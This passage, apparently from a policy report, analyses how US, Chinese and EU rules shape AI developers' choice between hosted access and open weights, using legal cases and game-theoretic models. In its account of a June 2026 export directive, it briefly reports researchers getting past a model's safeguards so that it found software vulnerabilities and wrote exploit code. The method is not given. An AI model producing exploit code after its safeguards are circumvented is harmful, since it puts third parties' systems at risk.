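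Closed models were also exempt if they had taken less compute to train than the most advanced published model, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. Suppose the most advanced published model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, but one trained with 5 × 10^26 would. If any company then published a more advanced model trained with 6 × 10^26, the second closed model would become exempt too, without any change to the model or the rule.

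The reasoning was based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that from existing models and tools. Keeping a closed model from foreign buyers achieves little if they can download a better one. But compute is only a rough measure of how good a model is, because a well-designed model can outperform one trained with more compute.

The moving threshold also gave closed developers a reason to want other companies to release large open models, because each such release would have exempted every smaller closed model from the licence requirement. A developer could have tried to exempt its own best model by publishing a larger but less efficient one, although BIS might have objected that the published model was not the most advanced.

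Companies could also have built closed models on open weights. Such models stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that open model had been trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, a company could have trained it for up to 10^26 more and kept the result secret without needing an export licence.

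The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the department had not yet published the formal notice, so the text of the regulations was unchanged. In June 2026, lawyers were still describing the rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy. The rule therefore provides no evidence of how developers would have responded to the moving threshold.

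### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

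On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It disabled both models for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

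The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The breadth of this one was new, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a provision of the EAR on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

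Mayer Brown considers both uses doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the customer received no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power now. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

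Anthropic objected mainly that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrated exploit for one of them. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but it raises the same problem of marginal risk as the 2025 rule. Because of the letter, users lost access to Fable 5 but kept access to Kimi K2.7, which could do what had caused the alarm.

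On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for some trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign staff. At about the same time, OpenAI complied with a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both Anthropic models, and access returned the next day.

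By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The directive thus led to much the same cooperation that is voluntary under the June order. This outcome supports MacCarthy's suspicion that refusing to volunteer is risky.

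### Whether publishing the weights would have made a difference

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, with no limits on redistribution, the military-intelligence ground would probably have failed. That ground applies only to items subject to the EAR, and § 734.7 normally excludes published software and technology. The other ground comes from the statute, so Commerce might argue that it can control an emerging technology even after publication, but it would first have to depart from its own regulations. A court might then have to decide whether the Constitution protects model weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats that question as unsettled.

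A licence requirement would also have achieved much less had the model's weights been public, because Anthropic could not have withdrawn the copies abroad or added the classifier that helped end the dispute to every copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Those chokepoints would have to be somewhere other than the developer.

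Export law therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to release models openly than the August framework does. Avoiding a voluntary review saves a developer a month at most, whereas publishing the weights may exempt a model from a letter that can halt all sales overnight. Even so, the benefit is modest for a company with a strong hosted business, and few companies would give away their best model to get it. The shutdown lasted 18 days, about 5% of a year. A developer that saw a one-in-ten chance of a similar shutdown each year would expect to lose about 0.5% of the model's annual revenue, plus whatever it lost in customers' trust.

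The timing of publication could matter more. If a letter arrived before the developer had published the weights, the exclusion would not protect them. The developer might then need a licence to put them online, even though no licence would be needed once they were published. A company that planned to publish a very capable model and expected officials to object would do best to publish it quickly and without warning, which would leave the government no chance to test it first.

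## China: rules on public services and draft controls on exporting models

China's main rules on generative AI apply to services, so a developer's duties at home depend mostly on whether it runs a service the public can use. China's export rules matter more to the choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In October 2026, the government proposed extending these export rules to the most advanced Chinese models.

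### Public services in China

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model, and a bank can give its staff a chatbot, without falling under the Measures.

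Offering a model through an API can count as providing a service, even if the provider is not Chinese. If Halden opened its API to the Chinese public from abroad and broke the rules, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), could have the service blocked. The Measures do not apply to a Chinese company that serves only users abroad.

A provider must use lawfully obtained training data, label synthetic images and videos, and keep banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state, out of its service's answers. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The company assesses its own service and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with details of its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.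 Officials review the file and test the service before the CAC accepts it. Although formally a filing, the process works much like a licence because companies normally wait for acceptance before they launch.

A 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee recommends at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When people check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices or the rights of individuals, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

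The Measures do not mention model weights. On a plain reading, a developer that only publishes weights does not have to file, because downloadable weights are not a service that generates content for the public. A company that builds a public chatbot on those weights is the provider, so it has to file and is responsible for the chatbot's answers, even though someone else trained the model.

The developer still has a commercial reason to file. Under the 2024 document, companies building on someone else's model were to choose one that had already been filed, and provincial regulators offer quicker registration for applications that use a filed model directly. Services built on an unfiled open-weight model are therefore harder to sell in China. The large Chinese developers mostly run their own public chatbots and have to file in any case, so the gap in the Measures mainly helps research institutes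 and foreign developers that publish weights and offer no service in China.

Running a model on the user's own device does not avoid the filing either. Seven generative AI services that run on phones completed it in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm 植德律师事务所. Their weights are on the customer's phone, but the phone maker still offers the public a service.

### Proposals to favour open source

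China had no general AI law in late 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in the 2025 plan with a vaguer commitment to legislate for the healthy development of AI. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and that month's issue from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所) describes it as a foundation for AI governance. In July the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, called for faster work on an AI law.

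Legal scholars have written drafts of their own. The best known is the Model AI Law, by a team under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Its second version, from April 2024, would limit liability for open source in two ways. Someone who publishes code modules for free would not be liable for them if they clearly and publicly explained what the modules do and how they could be unsafe. Someone who publishes a whole AI system for free could have their liability reduced or removed, but only if they proved that they had a compliance system that met national standards and had taken suitable safety measures.

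The second provision would suit Alibaba better than a group of volunteers, who would struggle to prove what it requires. The EU's AI Act exempts open developers from some paperwork before any harm occurs, while the scholars' draft would mostly help them after someone had been harmed.

Official safety guidance is more cautious about open models. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Neither the framework nor the scholars' draft has legal force, so regulators can't fine anyone for ignoring the framework, and a developer can't rely on the draft in court.

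### Talks with the companies in the summer of 2026

Export policy has moved faster. The Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks in June 2026 on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, and the planning agency also took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. In July Reuters reported that the authorities had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and that the talks covered their unreleased models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS. A group of legal scholars had also made an unofficial proposal.

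Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping urged support for open source in a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai, CNAS notes. He also called for monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. The draft that followed in October was far milder than a ban on releases.

The companies may have helped make the draft milder, but it is hard to establish what they objected to. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's questions and answers on the draft, in which a spokesperson said that officials had listened fully to the main companies' opinions but did not describe those opinions. Xi's support for open source would also explain the milder draft.

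### The draft catalogue of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, and exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. Unlisted technologies are free to export, though the exporter must register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export controls: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The AI technologies that would be banned include models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, the most sensitive class of national data, and AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Those that would be restricted include AI that helps people find software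 vulnerabilities.

The core technology of a large language model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities are among the top ten in the world.

Rong (荣, 2026) applied these tests to current models in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the global top ten, which meets the third test.

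The third test is the least predictable. It refers to assessments of performance, use or efficiency but does not name the rankings that count, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Public rankings also include a model only after people can use it. A developer that stayed below the other two thresholds could therefore publish its weights before anyone had ranked them, unless officials relied on the developer's own tests. A model that drops out of the top ten would no longer meet this test, even if it had not changed. The Biden administration's moving threshold would have worked similarly.

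### How the draft treats published weights

The Chinese text deals with open source in two places. One is the announcement, which Xinhua (新华网, 2026) carried as *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*. It excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Rong reads this as exempting DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, while ERNIE 5.0 stays restricted because it is closed.

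The ministry counts a new open-source release of AI technology as an export and would give it an automatic licence. Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the ministry's phrase for this, 即报即出, roughly "export as soon as reported". The developer of a restricted model would therefore still have to report to the ministry before publishing the weights, but other people could then pass them on without a licence. A model that used core data is in the banned category, so its developer presumably could not use the automatic licence.

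In ordinary legal usage, a work in the public domain has no owner, which is not true of a model under the MIT licence, let alone one under Kimi K3's. The ministries seem to mean only that the technology is publicly available. If so, a developer could keep commercial restrictions in its licence and still benefit from the exclusion, as it probably could under American export law but not under the EU's AI Act. However, a developer that has published its weights but not its training methods could still need an export licence to sell those methods abroad.

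For everything else, the ministry says the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. The table shows how that question would apply to a restricted model.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or other online service | outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | outside the controls |
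| New open-source release | automatic licence |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | automatic licence possible |
| A foreign customer's servers | ordinary licence |

Under the first row, customers abroad may use the API freely, but a developer that wants to run the model from a data centre near them has to put the weights there, which the ministry regards as deployment abroad. Deployment on the developer's own cloud may qualify for an automatic licence, but it is unclear what happens if the developer rents the servers. A person briefed on the matter told Reuters that researchers at major Chinese labs were asking for guidance on using foreign-owned servers to run and train models.

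The last row produces a stranger result. A Chinese developer that wants to install a restricted model on the servers of one bank in Singapore needs an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. If it publishes the weights instead, it gets an automatic licence, and the bank can download the model like anyone else. The draft thus applies the easier procedure to publication, which no one can reverse. This gives developers a reason to prefer open release to private licensing abroad, even though the draft treats both less favourably than an API.

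This approach makes sense if the government wants Chinese models to spread and mainly fears that foreign companies will buy up the technology behind them. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that it reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. The approach makes less sense as a safeguard against misuse, the first reason the ministry gives, because an automatic licence involves little or no testing.

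### Registration since 16 October

The ministries published the 40 additions as proposals, open to public comment until 15 November. The new bans and licence requirements do not apply until a revised catalogue takes effect. The previous revision, which covered battery materials among other things, took a little over six months from consultation to final text.

The announcement's registration requirement applied at once. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the Ministry of Commerce's website. The requirement covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, and anything else the ministry specifies. It also covers exports already under way on 16 October. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is listed. To register,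 they give the names of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value.

These cases do not include open-source release, and the form suits it badly because weights on a public website have no particular recipient or destination. Even so, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the registration formalities for the open-source release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型* (2026). DeepSeek had done the same, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state television.

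Both companies evidently thought that publishing weights under a licence could count as licensing technology for use abroad, or did not want to risk assuming otherwise. They finished the process within about a week, and MiniMax could include models it had not yet released, so the burden looks light. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusal, so on paper the process amounts to notification, although some press accounts call the result an approval. In practice, a company might still be unable to publish a model after officials had told it not to.

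The founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad told 财联社 that firms had previously been cautious because they had to judge the limits for themselves. If that is typical, a clear procedure could lead to more open releases, even though it adds a step.

The rule on foreign control has a recent precedent. Manus, a company whose AI agent became famous in 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus called it off. Rong treats the case as a major reason for the new controls. It is a clearer example of regulatory arbitrage than anything on record for the EU's exemption, though it involved a change of location and owner, not a change in how a model was released. Lawyers were already advising clients that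 such moves would attract scrutiny. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, wrote in April that since 2025 regulators had examined more than changes of ownership when AI technology left the country.

### Opposite incentives in China and the United States

The American review framework excludes open-weight models, so a developer can avoid it by publishing weights. Under the Chinese draft, which excludes API access, a developer can avoid the controls by keeping the weights private and offering the model through an API. The two governments also disagree about what counts as an export. The US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as requiring a licence, whereas China's Ministry of Commerce says that such use is not an export of the model's technology. Their approaches are most similar for weights that are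 already public, which both largely leave unrestricted.

Hosting a powerful model for users abroad is now the least regulated way for a Chinese developer to offer it. The Interim Measures don't apply, because they cover only services to the public in China, and the draft export controls wouldn't apply either. Publishing the weights also avoids the CAC's filing requirement but would involve the Ministry of Commerce under the draft controls. A chatbot for the Chinese public requires the filing but wouldn't fall under the export controls.

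The Chinese incentive is probably too weak to change many decisions. Suppose a developer expects to earn €6 million from hosted access alone and €6.5 million if it also publishes the weights. If the automatic licence costs €50,000 in staff time, publishing is still clearly better. Even a refusal would cost the developer only about €500,000, because it could still offer hosted access. The burden would be serious if supposedly automatic licences took months, since a competitor might publish something better in the meantime, or if a request to publish drew unwelcome attention to the company. Either could happen without any change to the text of the catalogue.

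Neither set of rules rewards what developers in its own country were already doing. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while the leading Chinese companies have published many of theirs. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as available within a week of the draft export controls. A move towards open weights in the United States and hosted access in China would therefore be easy to notice, but hard to attribute to the rules, because a Chinese company that has spent heavily on a model and is preparing to sell shares has other reasons to start charging for access.

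## Formal models of when an exemption changes the release decision

Halden should open its model if the duties cost more than it would lose by opening. Economists have built several models to try to explain the size of that loss. Qiu and colleagues started from the EU's exemption and built a game between a developer and a company that adapts the developer's AI model. Other economists have left exemptions out but say more about competition.

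### A developer, a fine-tuner and a regulator

In the game, a developer has trained a general-purpose model. A second firm, the fine-tuner, can train it further for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts, and sell the result. A regulator has already announced how open a model must be to be exempt from certain duties. The two firms first agree how to divide revenue. The developer then decides how open to make its model, and the fine-tuner decides how much to improve it.

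The outcome depends on these quantities:

- **w** is the openness the developer chooses, from 0 to 1. A model near 0 is closed, and at 1 the developer has published everything, including the training data, with no restrictions on use.
- **t** is the regulator's threshold. A model counts as open if w is at least t.
- **p** is the cost of the duties, which the developer bears only if w is below t.
- **a₀** is the model's performance before fine-tuning, and **a₁** its performance afterwards. Revenue equals a₁, so a model that performs twice as well earns twice as much.
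- **d** is the developer's share of that revenue if the model is fully closed.
- **e** is the reputation a developer gains from a fully open model, per unit of revenue.
- **c** is the cost of running the model, per unit of revenue.

The scale for w is crude because it reduces hosted access, weights, licence terms and training data to a single number. The EU's test is strict about licences and lenient about data, so it's hard to say what value of t it corresponds to.

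### Deriving the switching condition

Suppose the developer keeps its model almost completely closed, so that w is close to 0. It collects its share of revenue, pays to run the model and bears the cost of the duties:

closed = d·a₁ − c·a₁ − p

If it opens the model just far enough to qualify for the exemption, w equals t and the duties disappear:

open = e·t·a₁ + d·(1 − t)·a₁ − a₀·t − c·(1 − t)·a₁

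The first term is the gain in reputation, and the second is the revenue the developer can still collect. The third is the cost of documenting the model and releasing it safely, which Qiu and colleagues assume grows with both openness and performance. The last is the developer's remaining running cost, which is lower for an open model because its users pay for their own hosting.

Opening is the better choice when the second payoff is larger than the first. Subtracting d·a₁ and −c·a₁ from both sides leaves

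p > t·(d + a₀/a₁ − e − c)·a₁

The right-hand side is the developer's net loss from opening its model, which is the lost revenue plus the cost of the release, minus the reputation gained and the hosting costs saved. In the earlier table for Halden, this loss is the gap between C and O, and p corresponds to the table's K. The loss is proportional to t, so a stricter definition of open source requires a larger exemption to make opening worthwhile. The exemption also gives no reward for going beyond t, so a developer that opens its model only to qualify will stop exactly at that threshold, and data would show releases bunched there.

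The derivation uses the same value of a₁ in both payoffs, which is a simplification because a fine-tuner can do more with an open model than with a closed one.

### Strong and weak models

Suppose t = 0.5, d = 0.5, e = 0.15 and c = 0.01. For a strong model with a₀ = a₁ = 1, the condition is p > 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01) = 0.67, which is more than the developer's entire revenue share of 0.5. At p = 0.67, the developer wouldn't open the model, because it would lose 0.18 whether the model was open or closed. It would withdraw the model as soon as p passed 0.49, because staying closed would no longer be profitable.

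Under a looser definition of open source, with t = 0.25, however, the developer would switch once p passed 0.335 and would still earn 0.155. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, likewise presents a suitable range of thresholds that depends on how well the model performs.

For a weak model with a₀ = a₁ = 0.1, a p of just over 0.067 is enough. This threshold is lower because the developer's revenue share is a tenth as large, at 0.05, and the duties still have to cost more than that entire share. So far, the only difference between the two developers is that a fixed amount of paperwork is a greater burden on a small firm.

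The results differ substantially once the fine-tuner responds. In the game, its best response to a half-open model is to add about 0.19 to the model's performance, whatever the initial level. This improves the strong model modestly but nearly triples the weak model's performance, and the developer receives part of the extra revenue. The table shows the size of this effect if the revenue share stays at 0.5.

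| | Strong model (a₀ = 1) | Weak model (a₀ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue share if closed | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| p needed, with a₁ fixed | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| p needed, if the fine-tuner responds | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Developer's payoff after opening, if the fine-tuner responds | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| p needed, with a₁ fixed and no cost of opening | 0.17 | 0.017 |

The developer of the weak model now needs only a very small exemption and makes a profit after opening, while the developer of the strong model still wouldn't open at any value of p. So the condition with a₁ fixed is a reasonable guide for strong models but a poor one for weak models.

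The last row shows how much depends on the assumed cost of opening. In the game, making a strong model half open costs 0.5, as much as the developer's entire revenue share. This seems far too high for uploading weights and writing a usage guide, and testing is needed for a closed model too. The cost could be realistic if the developer did extensive safety work because it could never recall the release. Without this cost, the figure for the strong model drops from 0.67 to 0.17, and the developer would open the model instead of withdrawing it. If the fine-tuner also responds, the developer of the weak model would open it even without an exemption.

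The prediction that stronger models stay closed has some support. Jamison and Yu cite Habibi (2025), whose empirical work suggests that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model approaches the frontier. Qiu and colleagues compare models from 2022 to 2024 and find that the best closed models of each generation outperformed the open ones. But in their data, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 nearly matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months earlier, scoring 87.2% against 87.3% on the MMLU test of general knowledge.

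### Who gains when the rule works

Qiu and colleagues find three outcomes, depending on the model's strength and the rule. In one, both firms gain, as in the paper's example of a weak model with a₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and e = 0.1. With no rule, the developer keeps the model closed, the firms divide revenue almost evenly, and each earns about 0.048. Under a rule with t = 0.6 and p = 0.05, the developer opens the model to 0.6. The fine-tuner then raises performance from 0.10 to 0.27, and payoffs rise to 0.058 for the developer and 0.109 for the fine-tuner.

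The rule leads the developer to open its model by changing its bargain with the fine-tuner. The developer's share of the revenue it can still charge for rises from 53% to 97%, which makes opening worthwhile. Without the rule, a fine-tuner would be unwise to agree to 97%, because the developer could take that share, stay closed and earn about 0.092. The duties reduce those earnings to about 0.042, so the fine-tuner can be confident that the developer will open. Two real firms could probably get the same result by requiring openness in their contract, which weakens the example as an argument for regulation.

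When the model is strong, the rule can instead move value from the developer to the fine-tuner. Without a rule, the developer and the fine-tuner each earn about 0.49 when a₀ = 1. A rule that leads the developer to open the model improves the final product and raises the fine-tuner's payoff, but the developer loses more in revenue than it gains in reputation. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta giving up licensing revenue on Llama while others built cheap derivatives such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

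In the remaining case, the developer keeps the model closed and pays p. The fine-tuner is also worse off, because the developer negotiates a larger share of the revenue. Qiu and colleagues treat this as a pure loss, since openness hasn't increased. That understates the value of real duties, which at least produce the documentation or tests that the law requires.

They suggest penalties that rise with a model's performance, so that developers of strong models can't treat them as a business expense.

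### Adding competitors

Qiu and colleagues model only one developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* adds a rival that arrives later. An established developer sets a fee for its hosted model and decides how much to disclose. A customer, such as a company making a coding assistant, builds a product on the model and gets better at using it. When the rival appears, the customer can switch, and the more the first developer has disclosed, the easier switching is. The first developer keeps the customer only if the customer's experience with its model is worth at least as much as the disclosures are worth to the rival.

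The most profitable degree of openness therefore depends on how much customers learn. If they learn little, the developer expects to lose them anyway, so it opens fully and charges a high fee while it can. If they learn somewhat more, it restricts openness to keep them. If they learn a great deal, it cuts its fee and discloses more. With the parameter values used in the paper's figures, openness starts at its maximum of 1.5, falls to about 0.3 and then climbs back to about 1.4 as customers learn more. These shifts occur without any legal duty, so an observer could easily mistake a change in openness caused by competition for a response to an exemption.

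The paper also considers a law that makes full openness compulsory. A developer that would have charged a low fee to keep its customer can no longer keep that customer, so it raises the fee while the customer still has no alternative. In the same example, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the customer's first-period investment can fall by about 40%. Compulsory openness reduces total welfare only in a narrow range of the example, where customers learn a lot, and otherwise leaves it unchanged or increases it.

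An exemption constrains developers less than a compulsory rule, because they can decline it. But a developer that accepts it faces the same problem with rivals, who can study and reuse published weights far more easily than documentation meant for regulators and customers. The condition above doesn't include this disadvantage.

Competition can also make an exemption more powerful. *Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) models a closed developer whose customers can instead host a free open model. If the open model always performs at a fixed fraction of the closed one, perhaps because its makers imitate the closed model, the closed developer can keep its customers by cutting its price. It sometimes lowers quality too, since that also holds back the open model. If the open model improves independently, the closed developer has to offer better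 quality at a lower price, and it leaves the market once the open model is good enough.

In Wu and colleagues' model, the closed developer can't publish its own weights, though in practice it could do that instead of leaving. The price cuts in their model can be represented by a smaller d in the switching condition. Without the assumed cost of opening, the strong developer needed a p of 0.17 when its revenue share was 0.5. If competition from open models reduces that share to 0.2, it needs a p of only 0.02. A saving that was too small to change the release decision a year earlier could then be enough to change it.

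The benefits of openness have a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues reduce them to one number for reputation. Jamison and Yu give more weight to what a developer learns from the people who build on its model, and they cite a theoretical paper by Leisten (2025) in which publishing a model can be profitable if it creates enough demand for hosting or other services. If including these benefits raised e from 0.15 to 0.5, the 0.17 would fall slightly below zero, and the developer would open its model without any exemption.

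### The size of the incentive in each regime

The strong developer's 0.17 is 34% of its revenue share of 0.5, a rough benchmark for actual exemptions. A developer that gives up half its openness-dependent revenue, gains some reputation and has no other costs of opening would switch to open release only if the exemption saved it more than about a third of its hosted revenue. The table compares this threshold with savings based on figures from earlier sections. Halden and the Chinese developer each earn €6 million a year from hosted access.

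| Provision | Developer | Saving from opening, as a share of hosted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU exemption, below the systemic-risk tier | Halden | less than 7% |
| EU exemption, systemic-risk tier | frontier developer | none |
| US review framework, model sold for a year | frontier developer | up to 8% |
| US review framework, model sold for three months | frontier developer | up to about 33% |
| US export letter, one-in-ten chance a year | frontier developer | about 0.5% |
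| Chinese draft, automatic licence | Chinese developer | −0.8% |

Even the full €400,000 saving that Yew and colleagues cite would be far too small to justify Halden's moving from a closed model to an open one. It would be more likely to change a smaller developer's decision. If that developer's hosted revenue were €600,000, the saving would equal two-thirds of it, and other companies' improvements might also help make opening the model profitable.

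The EU exemption could also matter to a developer that already publishes weights under a restrictive licence. Suppose its openness is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5. By the same formula, again with no separate cost of opening, raising its openness by 0.05 would lose it about 3.4% of hosted revenue, or €204,000 for a firm of Halden's size. This is probably an overestimate, because a developer that freely chose 0.45 wouldn't lose much by going slightly further. The formula supports the expectation that the EU exemption will change licences more often than release modality.

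The EU exemption saves developers nothing at the top tier. The US exclusion is complete at that tier, but developers there also have the most hosted revenue to lose. A 30-day delay comes close to the 34% benchmark only if the model would otherwise have been on sale for three months.

The value of d is smaller for companies such as Meta, which depend less on selling access. With d = 0.2, the benchmark falls from 34% to 10% of hosted revenue. The delay would then be enough to change the release decision for the model with three months of sales, but not quite enough for the one with a year. If the framework exempts from review any model whose weights are published, whatever the licence, t is lower than in the EU and the developer has less to give up.

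The Chinese figure is negative because the draft adds a cost to open release.

### What the models leave out

Qiu and colleagues generally treat more openness and better performance as good, though they acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. When both firms gain from a more capable open model, the calculation leaves out the people someone later uses it to harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines how release affects welfare when capabilities spread unevenly, which is closer to what a safety regulator needs to know.

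*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a related game in which firms do choose how much to invest in safety. In this game, weak safety rules that apply only to companies adapting a model can make the final product less safe, because the original developer knows those companies must meet the minimum and does less safety work. Rules that apply to both the developer and the adapting companies prevent this. An exemption for open developers can create the same division of duties, for instance when the maker of a high-risk product has obligations that the supplier of its open-source components lacks.

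None of these models includes several developers who must each decide whether to accept an exemption. If one developer opens a strong model, the others earn less from hosting theirs, and the same saving might then be enough for them to open their models too. A small exemption could therefore start a chain of releases that a single-firm calculation would not predict. Qiu and colleagues also note that firms may aim for a threshold because they expect competitors to meet it, even if the penalty is minimal.

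The formal models also simplify by assuming there is only one regulator. Published weights are available everywhere, so a developer choosing how to release a model has to consider the consequences in every country where it operates. An American frontier developer that publishes its weights avoids the US review but still has its EU duties, while a Chinese developer might avoid EU paperwork but have to report the release at home.

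Unlike the duties in the game, the US framework is voluntary. A developer that publishes its weights therefore saves at most the cost of the review or what it would lose by refusing, whichever is smaller. If it would lose nothing by refusing, the exclusion gives it no incentive to publish. If MacCarthy is right that officials could punish a refusal, the exclusion is worth up to the full cost of the review. If customers prefer reviewed models, as some open developers fear, a developer that publishes weights to avoid the review would also lose some of its customers' trust, and the e in the condition would be smaller than Qiu and colleagues assume.

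## What developers have released, licensed and argued for since the rules appeared

The formal models predict that the EU exemption will affect how developers license their AI models more than how they release them. The American review framework and the Chinese draft could instead affect how developers release their most capable models. Some decisions since 2024 fit these predictions, but each also has a plausible commercial explanation.

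### Releases and licences since 2024

The table sets decisions by nine developers against the main legal dates. "Hosted" means that customers could use the model only through a service.

| Date | Developer | Decision or legal event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Mistral | Large 2: weights, for research only |
| September 2024 | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B: weights, with a user limit |
| September 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.2: weights, but no multimodal models for EU users |
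| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1: weights, MIT licence |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4: weights, with the same EU exclusion |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3: weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2: weights, MIT licence plus an attribution clause |
| July–August 2025 | (law) | Commission explains which licences qualify; EU model duties begin on 2 August |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss: weights, Apache 2.0 |
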